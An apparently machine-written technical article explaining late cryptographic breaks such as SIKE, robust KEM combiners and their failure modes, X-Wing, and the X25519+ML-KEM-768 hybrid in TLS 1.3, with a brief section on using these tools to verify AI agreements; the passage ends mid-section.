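# Hybrid cryptography and replaceable algorithms as protection against late breaks, and their use in verifying AI agreements

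## Late breaks and the two ways of preparing for them

Cryptography protects information with algorithms that anyone may read. Its security depends on a secret key and on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve fast enough without the key. For almost every widely used algorithm, nobody can prove that the problem is hard. Cryptographers instead come to trust a published design after others have spent enough years trying and failing to break it. Dustin Moody, who works on new standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Communications of the ACM that nobody can rule out a clever new attack, and that the most anyone can say for an algorithm is that many "smart people" have studied it for years without finding a promising way to break it.

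A *late break* is a serious attack on an algorithm that is discovered after experts have vetted the algorithm, a standards body has adopted it or companies have built it into products. Engineers can prepare for one by using a *hybrid*, which combines two or more algorithms so that the result stays secure while at least one of them is unbroken. They can also build systems with *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm in a working system without losing security or service.

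The best-known recent case is SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, which was designed to withstand quantum computers. Its underlying protocol, SIDH, dates from 2011. SIKE survived three rounds of the public competition for quantum-resistant algorithms that NIST opened in December 2016. In its July 2022 status report on the third round, NIST called SIKE promising but in need of further study, and advanced it to a fourth round as a candidate for later standardisation. The promotion came on 5 July, according to slides that Castryck and Decru made for a conference the next year. On 30 July they posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), which showed how to compute a user's secret key from the public one without a quantum computer. The first version of their program needed about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest of SIKE's proposed key sizes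 and under 24 hours for the largest, according to NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, and a later version cut the hour to about ten minutes. The title of Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* is a slight exaggeration, since the core belonged to an Intel Xeon, a server chip.

### Three kinds of late break

A mathematical attack broke SIKE. The user's secret was an isogeny, a special kind of map from one elliptic curve to another, and the public key revealed the second curve and where the map sends a few chosen points. Cryptographers had known for years that those extra points might be a weakness. In its report, NIST mentioned attacks that used them against variants of the protocol but found no impact on SIKE itself. It put more of its criticism into the designers' assumption about how much memory an attacker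 could have, an error that might lower the rated strength of the larger key sizes by one level.

Castryck and Decru used the extra points to check guesses. Their attacker guesses a small piece of the secret map, glues two elliptic curves into a more complicated object, follows a chain of maps from there, and checks whether the last step splits back into two curves. If it does, the guess was right and the attacker moves on to the next piece. For the smallest key size, the secret amounts to 137 digits in base three. Guessing all the digits together would mean searching 3^137 combinations, about 10^65, but testing them more or less one at a time takes only a few hundred tries.

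That also explains why longer keys didn't help. The usual remedy for a weakening algorithm is to enlarge the key until the attack is impractical again, but the attack broke even SIKE's largest proposed key in less than a day. SIKE's team acknowledged the break and advised against using the scheme, and attempts to patch it either failed or introduced new weaknesses, as Alagic, Bros and colleagues report in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (2025).

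Most mathematical progress against an algorithm is less dramatic. During the same competition, better attacks pushed all three key sizes of Kyber slightly below their claimed strength, at least by estimates that ignore the work of reading from memory. NIST chose Kyber anyway and standardised it in 2024 as ML-KEM. Small losses of strength like these are routine, and engineers leave a margin for them. A late break is an attack that uses up that margin.

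A flaw in an implementation is a different kind of failure, because the algorithm itself remains sound. One example is FrodoKEM, another candidate in NIST's competition. Around the start of the third round, an attack appeared on its software, which did not run in constant time. When a program's running time depends on the secret it is handling, an observer who measures that time precisely can work out the secret. FrodoKEM's team fixed the code without changing the mathematics. Such a flaw puts only people running the faulty code at risk, and a software update usually fixes it, unless the flaw is in a chip that can't be updated.

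The third kind of late break comes from a new machine, the quantum computer, which uses quantum states to do certain calculations far faster than any ordinary computer could. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet traffic today, including X25519, a widely used key exchange. Since the algorithm is already known, all that remains is for somebody to build the machine. That makes this the one late break that everybody can see coming, although nobody knows the date, and it is why NIST held its competition. The replacements rely on other problems, chiefly problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions), which cryptographers conjecture to be hard for quantum computers too.

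### What the tools do

How much a late break hurts depends on what the algorithm was for.

*Key exchange* provides secrecy by letting a browser and a bank with no prior contact agree on a secret number, even if an eavesdropper hears every message between them. In the classic version, Diffie-Hellman, both sides know a public number g. The browser picks a secret x and sends g^x, the bank picks a secret y and sends g^y, and each side can then compute g^(xy). The eavesdropper sees g^x and g^y but has no practical way to compute g^(xy) from them. X25519 does the same with points on an elliptic curve.

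A *key encapsulation mechanism* (KEM) reaches the same end through three algorithms. Key generation produces a public key and a secret key. Encapsulation uses the public key to produce a fresh shared secret and a ciphertext that hides it. Decapsulation uses the secret key to recover the shared secret from the ciphertext. In a web connection, the browser generates the keys and sends the public one, the server encapsulates and sends back the ciphertext, and the browser decapsulates. ML-KEM works like this, and *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron) describes Diffie-Hellman in the same three steps so that one design can cover both. The standard security test for a KEM requires that an attacker be unable to tell the shared secret from a random string, even if they can have any ciphertext other than the one under attack decapsulated on request.

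A *signature* provides authenticity. A phone maker signs each software update with a secret key, and every phone checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the update. In the test for signatures, the attacker can collect signatures on as many messages as it likes, and must produce a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes. Someone who downloads a large file can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one on the publisher's website. The comparison is worth something only if nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Hash functions are also the simplest way to make a *commitment*, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. In a sealed-bid auction each bidder can publish the hash of the bid together with a long random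 number, and reveal both when bidding closes. The commitment is *binding* if the bidder cannot open it to a different bid, and *hiding* if the others cannot read the bid early. (The random number is there because bids are easy to guess, and a rival could otherwise hash every plausible price and look for a match.)

A cryptographic *proof* is data that convinces somebody that a claim is true, often while keeping the evidence private. For example, the holder of a digital identity card might prove that she is over 18 without disclosing her date of birth. Whoever checks the proof relies on its *soundness*, which means that a false claim has only a negligible probability of passing.

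*Attestation* is a signed statement by a hardware device about the software it is running. A company that rents a server in a distant data centre may want to know that the server runs only the program it sent. The server's processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer put inside the chip. This is another case of authenticity, applied to a machine, and it depends on the signature algorithm, the hash function, and the chip's ability to keep its key secret from whoever owns the chip.

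### Which breaks reach into the past

Anyone who can tap a cable can store encrypted traffic without being able to read it. If the key exchange fails ten years later, for any reason, they can decrypt the recording. Security engineers call this *harvest now, decrypt later*. Stebila and colleagues cite it as a reason some users want quantum-resistant key exchange before a suitable quantum computer exists.

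Suppose an organisation needs R years to move to a new algorithm, and its messages have to stay secret for S years. The last message under the old algorithm goes out in year R and must stay secret until year R + S, so a break before then does damage. If the move takes 5 years and messages must stay secret for 25, the old algorithm has to last 30 more years. A break does less harm to earlier messages, because they have less time left to stay secret, but no later action can protect a copy that the attacker already holds.

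Logins are different because a website checks a visitor's credentials when the visitor logs in. Somebody who learns in 2036 how to forge the signatures used in 2026 can't go back and log in. Stebila and colleagues leave authentication out of their specification because session authentication "cannot be retroactively broken".

Signatures that people check long after signing are still vulnerable to a late break. A contract or an inspection report has readers for decades, and if the signature scheme has been broken by 2036, a reader that year who finds a signed page dated 2026 cannot tell whether the signer produced it then or a forger produced it last week. A commitment must stay binding from sealing to opening, which is an afternoon for an auction but could be years for an archive. Hiding is a form of secrecy, so it may have to last much longer. A proof's soundness matters when someone checks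 it. A verifier who checked a proof before anyone could fake one has lost nothing, but someone who first sees it after the break has no reason to believe it without independent evidence that it predates the break.

### Layering and replacement

A hybrid protects a connection before anyone knows that the protection is needed. If a connection derives its key from both X25519 and ML-KEM, an attacker with a new method against lattices must still break the elliptic curve, even on the first day, when the attacker may be the only person who knows of the method. Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs (2026) state in *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, a draft specification, that a correct construction protects against the failure of either component from any cause, including quantum computers, ordinary cryptanalysis and timing flaws in software. Trials of SIKE on real internet connections before 2022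 used a hybrid of this kind.

The protection always requires extra computation and, above all, larger messages, because the public keys and ciphertexts of quantum-resistant schemes run from hundreds of bytes to over a hundred kilobytes. Stebila and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a hybrid in an ideal world, where one algorithm would inspire enough confidence by itself. If ML-KEM is the part that breaks, the connection rests on X25519 alone, which stops only attackers without a quantum computer. Attackers who record traffic during that period could decrypt it when they eventually get one.

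On the day of a break, a system with excellent agility and one broken algorithm is as exposed as a system with no agility at all. Its owners have to hear of the attack, believe it, have a substitute ready and install it on every machine, and replacing the algorithm can't recover what leaked in the meantime. NIST called for candidates in December 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024, so a search that began on the day of the break would take most of a decade. This is why NIST went on testing KEMs after it had chosen one. Alagic and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the risk that a single breakthrough leaves no usable standard for key establishment. In March 2025 NIST picked HQC, which rests on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, and expected to need about two more years to finish the standard. SIKE, whose mathematics resembled neither, might have widened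 the choice further.

Replacing a broken algorithm restores the safety margin, which a hybrid alone cannot do. Once one algorithm in a two-algorithm hybrid is broken, security depends entirely on the other, and the broken one only adds extra bytes until someone replaces it. A hybrid therefore gives operators time after a break, and agility lets them use it to replace the broken algorithm.

### Agreements about AI

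States that distrust each other may still want to limit how both of them train and use artificial intelligence, and each would want to check that the other was complying. The proposed methods rely on the same tools as the bank and the auction. An operator might publish hashes of its training records as commitments and open some of them later for inspectors, chips might attest to the workloads they run, and signatures and encryption would protect the evidence on its way from the *prover*, the party whose conduct is in question, to the *verifier*, the party checking it. Little has been published on what would happen to such an arrangement if one of the tools broke. Replacement depends on learning of a break, which is less certain here than in ordinary commerce. Castryck and Decru are academics and posted their attack publicly, but a state that found an equally good attack on its rival's commitments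 or attestation keys would have every reason to keep it secret, and the rival might never know to replace them.

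## How two shared secrets are combined into one key

A hybrid key exchange gives both sides two shared secrets, such as one from X25519 and one from ML-KEM, but the connection needs a single key. The rule that joins the secrets is called a *combiner*. Several obvious combiners are insecure, some of them even when nobody has broken either component.

### Robust combiners

Cryptographers first studied the problem with ciphers. In a *cascade*, the sender encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with a second cipher under an independent key. An attacker who can break the cascade by choosing the messages can also break either cipher alone. The attacker makes up a key for the other cipher, uses it to add the missing layer, and runs the same attack. The cascade is therefore at least as hard to break as the stronger of its two ciphers.

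*Hybrid Key Encapsulation Mechanisms and Authenticated Key Exchange* (Bindel, Brendel and colleagues, 2018) traces this line of work to Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich, who studied cascades in the 1980s. It credits Danny Harnik and colleagues with introducing the term *robust combiner* in 2005. A robust combiner takes several schemes for the same task and builds a new one that is secure if at least one of the originals is, without anyone having to know which. Harnik's group only sketched a combiner for key agreement. Giacon, Heuer and Poettering (2018) studied combiners for KEMs in *KEM Combiners*, which they believed was the first study of the subject.

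Their design runs the KEMs in parallel. The combined public key is a list of the component public keys, and the combined ciphertext is a list of the component ciphertexts. A *core function* then turns the shared secrets, and optionally the ciphertexts, into one session key. The main task is to find a good core function, because one that always returned the same key would make the hybrid insecure however strong the KEMs were.

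### Why XOR fails

The simplest way to combine two secrets, k1 and k2, is XOR, which compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If k1 is random and unknown to an attacker, then k1 XOR k2 is too, whatever k2 is. Giacon and colleagues prove that an XOR hybrid is secure against an attacker who only listens, as long as one of its components is.

Many attackers can also send messages of their own, so the standard security test for KEMs allows a *chosen-ciphertext attack*. In this attack, the key's owner will decapsulate anything the attacker sends, even altered copies of the target ciphertext, except the target itself.

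People can accidentally give away the equivalent of a key, even though no sensible owner would hand one out on request. *Split-key PRFs and Extended Hybrid Security for KEM Combiners* (Millerjord, Stebila and Steckel) gives the example of encrypted email. People often quote the original message when they reply, so an attacker who sends a doctored email may get its decrypted contents back.

Call the target ciphertext (c1, c2) and its secrets k1 and k2, so that the session key is k1 XOR k2. The attacker uses the owner's public keys to make two fresh ciphertexts, d1 and d2, and therefore knows their secrets, m1 and m2. The attack takes two queries:

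- The attacker sends (c1, d2) and receives k1 XOR m2. XORing that with m2 leaves k1.
- The attacker sends (d1, c2) and receives m1 XOR k2. XORing that with m1 leaves k2.

With four-bit secrets, if k1 is 1011 and m2 is 0011, the first answer is 1000, and 1000 XOR 0011 gives back k1, 1011. The rules allow both queries because neither was the target itself.

An attacker who copied d1 and d2 from someone else's traffic, and doesn't know their secrets m1 and m2, needs a third query. This query submits the pair (d1, d2) and returns m1 XOR m2. When the attacker XORs all three answers, m1 and m2 cancel because each appears twice, leaving the target key, k1 XOR k2.

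Bindel and colleagues call these mix-and-match attacks, and they work even when both KEMs are secure. Each KEM protects its own ciphertext, but the combined key does not tie c1 to c2. An XOR hybrid can therefore be weaker against an active attacker than either component alone.

### Hashing the ciphertexts as well

Hashing the two secrets together stops the cancelling. Let K = H(k1 || k2), where H is a hash function and || means writing one string after the other. An attacker who sends (c1, d2) now learns only H(k1 || m2), which doesn't help them find k1.

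This rule still fails if one component lets different ciphertexts lead to the same secret, even if the other component is flawless. Suppose the attacker can turn c2 into another ciphertext that also decapsulates to k2. They send c1 with the altered c2, which counts as a new ciphertext, and the owner's computer computes H(k1 || k2) and gives them the target key.

Giacon and colleagues prove the point about XOR with a toy KEM that has two possible ciphertexts, 0 and 1, which both give the same secret. The same KEM defeats H(k1 || k2) just as easily. X25519 has a milder form of this fault. Its public values are 255 bits long but are sent as 32 bytes, or 256 bits, and the receiver ignores the extra bit. Anyone can flip that bit to get a different ciphertext with the same shared secret. A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM that hashed only the two secrets would therefore fail the chosen-ciphertext test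 even if both components were unbroken.

The repair is to hash the ciphertexts too, so that K = H(k1 || k2 || c1 || c2). Any change to either ciphertext then changes the input to the hash, so the owner's answer to a tampered query is unrelated to the target key. Giacon and colleagues prove this rule secure as long as one KEM is secure and H behaves like a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random string for each new input. No real hash function is a random oracle, so the proof is good evidence that the design has no structural flaw, but it doesn't guarantee security with any particular hash.

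Giacon and colleagues also looked for rules that need weaker assumptions. A *pseudorandom function* (PRF) takes a key and an input, and its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. One possible rule XORs the secrets, uses the result as the key of a PRF F, and feeds in the ciphertexts: K = F(k1 XOR k2, c1 || c2). This rule can also fail. Giacon and colleagues construct a PRF with one extra key bit. When that bit is 1, the function flips a bit of the ciphertexts before processing them. They pair it with a broken KEM that has two ciphertexts whose secrets differ in exactly that key bit. When the attacker replaces one ciphertext with the other, the key bit changes too, the two changes cancel, and the owner computes the target key.

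Nobody would design F that way, but it still meets the definition of a PRF, which covers a single random key and not pairs of related keys. When the secrets are combined by XOR, an attacker who controls one component can create such pairs.

### What the proofs require

Giacon and colleagues therefore define the property a core function needs, that of a *split-key pseudorandom function*. Such a function takes several keys and a label, and its output must look random as long as one of the keys is random and secret, even if the attacker chooses all the others anew for each query. The attacker may not use the same label twice. In a KEM combiner the label is the list of ciphertexts, and an attacker gains nothing by querying the same list again.

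Their main theorem holds if the core function is a split-key PRF and at least one KEM is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. If KEM 1 is the sound one, the bound is

Adv(hybrid) ≤ 2 × (Adv(KEM 1) + Adv(core function)),

where Adv, the *advantage*, measures how much better than guessing an attacker can do. If nobody can get an advantage above 2^-100 against either part, nobody can get one above 2^-98 against the hybrid. The same bound holds with any other component in place of KEM 1, so the best one counts.

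The proof replaces k1 with a fresh random string. An attacker who noticed the swap would have broken KEM 1. The core function now has one truly random key, so its output for the target looks random. A mix-and-match query such as (c1, d2) still uses k1 but has a different label, and its answer is unrelated to the target key. The proof then restores the real k1, and the attacker can't notice this change either.

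One function that meets the definition is F(k1, c) XOR F(k2, c), where c is both ciphertexts and F is any ordinary PRF. It needs no random oracle, but it must process the ciphertexts once for every component, and post-quantum ciphertexts can be long. Millerjord and colleagues built another function, which uses a PRF to mix each secret with the label and stretch each result to 1,796 bits. It then multiplies the joined string by a random public number in a finite field and keeps 256 bits of the product. The security of this last step doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. They acknowledge that their function is slower than the earlier construction, but it joins the secrets by concatenation, which NIST approves for deriving keys, unlike XOR.

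Bindel and colleagues instead assume a *dual PRF*, a function of two inputs whose output looks random if either input is random and secret. A dual PRF has no input for a label, so they use it to combine the two secrets and then add the ciphertexts with an ordinary PRF: K = PRF(dPRF(k1, k2), c1 || c2). Their theorem requires a dual PRF, a PRF and one secure KEM, and it covers attackers who have a quantum computer but can send only non-quantum messages to the key's owner. They modelled the construction on a proposal for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

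Aviram, Dowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical (Post-Quantum) Key Combiners from One-Wayness and Applications to TLS* that security proofs treat the combiner as a dual PRF, while protocols mostly use HKDF, a standard method of deriving keys with a hash function. The gap between proofs and practice has since narrowed. Millerjord and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Backendal, Bellare, Günther and Scarlata that HMAC, the keyed hash inside HKDF, is a dual PRF under certain conditions and with some idealisation. Millerjord and colleagues also argue that hybrids don't need a dual PRF, because many functions that aren't dual PRFs still combine keys safely.

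### X-Wing's shortcut

Hashing long ciphertexts takes time, and Barbosa, Connolly and colleagues (2024) avoid most of it in X-Wing, a ready-made hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes. X-Wing hashes both secrets, X25519's ciphertext and public key, and a fixed label, but leaves out ML-KEM's 1,088-byte ciphertext and 1,184-byte public key. This shrinks the input from about 2,400 bytes to 134. X-Wing's hash, SHA3-256, processes input in 136-byte blocks, so it has to process only one block instead of eighteen.

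This resembles the mistake described above, because changing the ML-KEM ciphertext no longer directly changes the input to the hash. It is safe if ML-KEM has *ciphertext second-preimage resistance* (C2PRI), meaning that given an honestly made ciphertext, nobody can find a different one that decapsulates to the same secret. ML-KEM has this property as long as it is secure, because anyone who could find such a ciphertext could use it to win the chosen-ciphertext test. But a hybrid needs the property to hold even if ML-KEM is broken.

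When Bas Westerbaan, Deirdre Connolly and colleagues announced X-Wing to two internet standards groups, they explained that it does survive because of ML-KEM's Fujisaki-Okamoto transform. Encapsulation starts from a random 32-byte message. ML-KEM hashes this message together with a hash of the public key, and the output supplies both the shared secret and all the randomness for encrypting the message. Each message therefore has exactly one valid ciphertext under a given public key. Decapsulation recovers the message, encrypts it again in the same way and compares the result with the received ciphertext. If they don't match, it returns a random-looking string computed from the received ciphertext and a stored secret.

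If a second ciphertext produced the same shared secret, it would have to either encrypt a different message or be invalid. In both cases, two different inputs to a hash function would have to produce the same 32 bytes. An attacker who can solve the lattice problem can read the message, but that doesn't help them find two such inputs.

X-Wing has two security proofs, one for each component that might fail. If ML-KEM is broken, X-Wing is still secure against attackers who lack quantum computers, as long as ML-KEM still has C2PRI, the hash behaves like a random oracle and the *strong Diffie-Hellman problem* is hard for X25519. In that problem, the attacker must compute g^(xy) from g^x and g^y using an oracle that checks certain guesses. If X25519 is broken, X-Wing is still secure against quantum attackers, as long as ML-KEM is secure and the hash is a PRF when keyed with ML-KEM's secret.

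The saving makes the hybrid depend on ML-KEM's software performing its comparison step. Lattice decryption tolerates small errors, so if a faulty program skipped that step, an attacker could alter the ciphertext slightly without changing the message or the secret. The full hash would protect against this fault, but X-Wing's shorter one would not. Replacing the lattice component also becomes harder, because the substitute must have C2PRI too. According to Connolly and colleagues, researchers have proved it for HQC, the code-based scheme that NIST picked as a second KEM, and for FrodoKEM, Classic McEliece and sntrup.

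### The 2026 draft specification

Connolly and colleagues turned these results into a menu for engineers, in a draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organisation. The July 2026 version covers hybrids of exactly two components, one post-quantum and one traditional, and gives four frameworks:

| Framework | Traditional component | Post-quantum ciphertext and public key in the hash? |
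|---|---|---|
| UG | Diffie-Hellman group, such as X25519's | Yes |
| UK | KEM | Yes |
| CG | Diffie-Hellman group | No, relies on C2PRI |
| CK | KEM | No, relies on C2PRI |

X-Wing follows the CG pattern. The proof for UK is Giacon and colleagues' proof with a small change, because the draft also hashes the public keys. Members of the drafting team published new proofs for UG and CK in 2026. UG is the safer choice for someone who expects to replace the post-quantum part later and doesn't want to check each replacement for C2PRI.

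Hashing the public keys and ciphertexts along with the shared secrets ties each session key to one public key and one ciphertext, as long as nobody can find collisions in the hash. This binding is a separate goal from secrecy. In some protocols that lack it, an attacker who has obtained an old secret key can make two people arrive at the same session key although each believes they are using a different public key or ciphertext. Such attacks have affected protocols that used KEMs. The shorter frameworks need the post-quantum KEM to provide some of this binding. The evidence for binding is weaker than for secrecy, because the draft gives only informal arguments and leaves the rigorous proofs to a forthcoming paper.

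By default, a hybrid's owner now stores one random seed, which a *pseudorandom generator* expands into the secret keys for both components. This keeps storage simple and makes it hard to extract one key and use it elsewhere. Connolly and colleagues forbid using a key pair from a hybrid to run a component algorithm by itself, or using a key pair made for a standalone component in a hybrid.

### Component keys used on their own

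The usual proofs assume that nobody breaks that rule. Millerjord and colleagues examine what happens when somebody does, for instance when a company that already has an ML-KEM key and an elliptic-curve key lists the two together as its hybrid key. An attacker with the hybrid ciphertext (c1, c2) can send c1 and c2 to the owner separately, each as an ordinary message for its own algorithm. If the owner's system reveals the resulting secrets, k1 and k2, the attacker can compute the hybrid key without breaking either algorithm. Hashing the ciphertexts into the key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker already knows them.

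The standard definition of security doesn't capture this because it lets the attacker query only the hybrid. Millerjord and colleagues also give the attacker access to each component on its own, and show that a hybrid can meet the standard definition but fail this stricter one.

The proposed remedy is to process every secret with a PRF before any other use. When a component works alone, the system outputs PRF(k, c), where c is the ciphertext. Inside the hybrid, the core function receives PRF(k1, label) and PRF(k2, label), where the label is a special value reserved for hybrids. An attacker then can't use what they learn from the standalone algorithm against the hybrid. The proof requires a PRF for each component, a split-key PRF as the core function and one KEM secure against chosen-ciphertext attack.

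S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, comes close to this arrangement. It doesn't explicitly ban key reuse, and a recipient might support ML-KEM both alone and as part of a hybrid. But a key-derivation function turns the shared secret into a second key, which encrypts a third key, which encrypts the message. An attacker hoping for replies that quote the decrypted message would therefore see at most the effects of the processed secret. A protocol that used the raw secret would lack this protection, so the ban in the IRTF draft is a sensible default even though careful processing can make reuse safe.

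### Fixed lengths and weak hashes

Concatenation does not record where one string ends and the next begins. If secrets can vary in length, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same input as "a" followed by "bc", so two different pairs of secrets produce the same key. The hash function can also take longer to process longer secrets, and the Lucky Thirteen and Raccoon attacks on TLS exploited timing differences of this kind. Connolly and colleagues therefore allow only components whose secrets have a fixed length. X25519 and ML-KEM both qualify, since each produces a 32-byte secret.

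A weak hash function creates a less obvious danger. Aviram and his co-authors raised it with the group that maintains TLS and illustrated it with an old attack on APOP, a way of logging in to email. In APOP, the server sends a challenge and the client replies with the MD5 hash of the challenge followed by the password. Researchers have known how to make MD5 collisions, pairs of inputs with the same hash, since 2004. An attacker posing as the server prepares two colliding strings that both end in "a", removes the "a" from each, and sends the rest as challenges in two sessions. If the password begins with "a", that letter completes both strings, and the two replies match. Trying every possible first byte takes at most 512 sessions, and the attacker can then move on to the next byte.

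The attack works because the attacker controls the content and length of the data before the secret, and can therefore place just one unknown character inside the colliding part. A hybrid that hashes k1 || k2 is somewhat similar, since one side of a KEM exchange can influence the resulting secret. But fixed lengths prevent the attacker from shifting k2 one byte at a time.

Aviram and his co-authors proposed using each secret as the key for an HMAC of the other, XORing the two results and hashing once more. They knew of no complete attack on TLS, which also mixes in random values from both sides, and presented the proposal as an extra precaution. They expected it to stay secure as long as nobody could work backwards from hashes to inputs, a much weaker requirement than collision resistance and one that even MD5 still meets in practice. The IRTF draft kept concatenation and adopted the fixed-length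 rule.

### The hash has no backup

All of these hybrids stay secure if either KEM is broken, but the four frameworks in the IRTF draft also depend on a secure key-derivation function. Connolly and colleagues require that function to be practically indistinguishable from a random oracle, even for a quantum attacker, and recommend that it be at least as strong as the stronger component. If an attacker could predict its output without knowing the shared secrets, the final key would be exposed even if both KEMs were secure. The generator that expands the seed must also be secure, because both secret keys are derived from its output.

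Designers accept this because they trust hash functions more than they trust KEMs. Giacon and colleagues argue that quantum computers should do only limited and controllable damage to hash functions such as SHA-256 and ciphers such as AES, and that it is often easier to assume these tools are secure than to assume a problem in number theory is hard. Hash functions can also be broken late, as MD5 was, but the effect depends on the kind of break. Most of the secrecy proofs require only a PRF, while the proofs that tie a key to one ciphertext require collision resistance. A collision attack would therefore threaten the binding properties first, and wouldn't by itself let anyone decrypt recorded traffic.

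Some combiners depend less on one hash. Giacon and colleagues prefer one that encrypts a fixed value with a cipher under k1, encrypts the result under k2, and uses the output as the key of a PRF that processes the ciphertexts. With AES as the cipher and SHA-256 inside the PRF, the proof holds if either one is ideal and the other meets its ordinary security definition. SHA-256 can therefore be less than ideal, but the proof no longer applies if it is broken.

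Bindel and colleagues propose a combiner called XOR-then-MAC, which splits each shared secret in two. The XOR of the first parts becomes the session key, and the second parts are keys for a *message authentication code* (MAC), a tag on the ciphertexts that only somebody with the keys can compute. The owner rejects any ciphertext with a wrong tag, so mix-and-match queries return nothing. Some MACs are secure without any unproven assumption. For example, if the tag is am + b in a finite field, where m is the message and a and b are secret numbers used only once, a forger can do no better than guess.

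In principle this removes the hash from the combiner, but ML-KEM's 32-byte secret is too short to provide both a full-length session key and a MAC key. Bindel and colleagues suggest stretching short secrets pseudorandomly, which again requires a secure function. ML-KEM also uses SHA-3 to produce its shared secret, so a serious enough failure of SHA-3 could damage the lattice component before its secret reached the combiner.

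## X25519 with ML-KEM-768 in an internet connection

Recent browsers use a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 whenever they open a secure page on a server that supports it. The hybrid works inside TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Every TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, a few messages in which the browser and the server agree on keys and the server proves its identity.

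Two documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards organisation, describe the method. RFC 9954 (Stebila and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the general design and leaves the choice of algorithms open. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, RFC 10024, August 2026) applies that design to ML-KEM. It defines three pairings, and the official register of TLS methods marks only X25519MLKEM768 as recommended. The other two replace X25519 with NIST-approved elliptic curves.

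### The handshake

The browser makes a new ML-KEM key pair and a new X25519 secret, x. Its first message carries a 1,216-byte *share*, made up of the 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key followed by the 32-byte X25519 value g^x. Both lengths are fixed, so the share has no marker between the two parts. In TLS, the pair is a single method with its own number, 4588, so the browser and server never negotiate the halves separately.

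The browser doesn't yet know whether the server supports the hybrid. It can therefore send a second share for X25519 alone, and Stebila and colleagues let it use the same g^x in both. An older server ignores the hybrid and answers the plain share. The connection then works without an extra round trip, but it has no protection against quantum computers. (An attacker on the network might try to bring about that outcome on purpose, which engineers call a *downgrade*.)

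A server that supports the hybrid first checks the ML-KEM public key, which consists of 768 numbers between 0 and 3,328 and a 32-byte seed. Each number is stored in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095, so the server has to confirm that every number is in range. If one isn't, the server ends the connection with an error. Otherwise it encapsulates, which gives it a 32-byte shared secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext. It also picks its own X25519 secret, y, and computes the second shared secret, g^(xy). It replies with the ciphertext and g^y, which total 1,120 bytes.

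The browser checks the ciphertext's length and decapsulates it. If someone altered the ciphertext in transit, decapsulation returns a random-looking secret instead of an error. The two sides then end up with different keys, and the browser can't decrypt the server's next message. Both sides must also reject an all-zero X25519 result, because a dishonest party can force it by sending one of a few special values, whatever the other side's secret is.

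Each side now has two 32-byte secrets and joins them into a 64-byte string, with ML-KEM's first. The name X25519MLKEM768 suggests the opposite order, and the other two pairings do put the elliptic-curve secret first. ML-KEM's secret comes first here because, under US federal standards, a system may derive a key from two secrets if an approved method, running in certified software, produced the first one. The ML-KEM software therefore needs a certificate, but the X25519 software does not.

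TLS turns the string into keys through a fixed series of HKDF steps, the *key schedule*. The string enters at the second step:

handshake secret = HKDF-Extract(earlier secret, ML-KEM secret || X25519 secret)

The earlier secret comes from a key that the two sides kept from a previous connection, or from a string of zeros if they have none. An ordinary connection uses the X25519 secret alone in place of the 64-byte string, and the rest of the schedule is the same. Both sides use the handshake secret to derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, including the server's certificate. A further step produces the main secret, from which both sides derive the keys for the page.

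### Why the transcript matters

At first sight TLS makes a mistake that breaks other hybrids, because it joins the two secrets and leaves out the ciphertexts. But it adds them one step later. Whenever TLS derives a working key for encrypting traffic, it also feeds in a hash of the *transcript*, which means all the handshake messages up to that point:

working key = HKDF-Expand(handshake secret, label, hash of transcript)

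The transcript contains both shares, and therefore ML-KEM's public key and ciphertext as well as both X25519 values. Each X25519 value has a spare bit that the receiver ignores. If an attacker flips that bit in the server's reply, neither shared secret changes, but the browser's transcript now differs from the server's, so their working keys differ too and the connection fails. The server also signs the transcript, so an attacker who wants to tamper with a share must also forge a signature.

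Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security analysis "relies crucially" on the transcript, and that a similar hybrid may not be secure in another protocol. An encrypted email format that hashed the same 64 bytes and used the result directly would have no transcript, so the flipped bit would go undetected.

SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers, is close enough to TLS for a similar argument to work. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, hashes the ML-KEM and X25519 secrets together, then derives its keys from the result and from a hash of the messages the two sides exchanged.

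The messaging app Signal has a harder problem because the recipient may be offline. The sender has to use public keys that the recipient left on Signal's servers, so there is no two-way handshake to hash. In 2023 Signal began mixing a secret from Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, with several from X25519. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues analysed the first version that year and found that it depended on a property of Kyber, which ties each shared secret to the recipient's public key. The standard security definition for KEMs doesn't require this property, so Signal's protocol might have been open to attack with another KEM that met the definition.

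### What a recording reveals

Suppose that somebody records a whole session today. The recording contains the two shares in the clear, followed by encrypted data.

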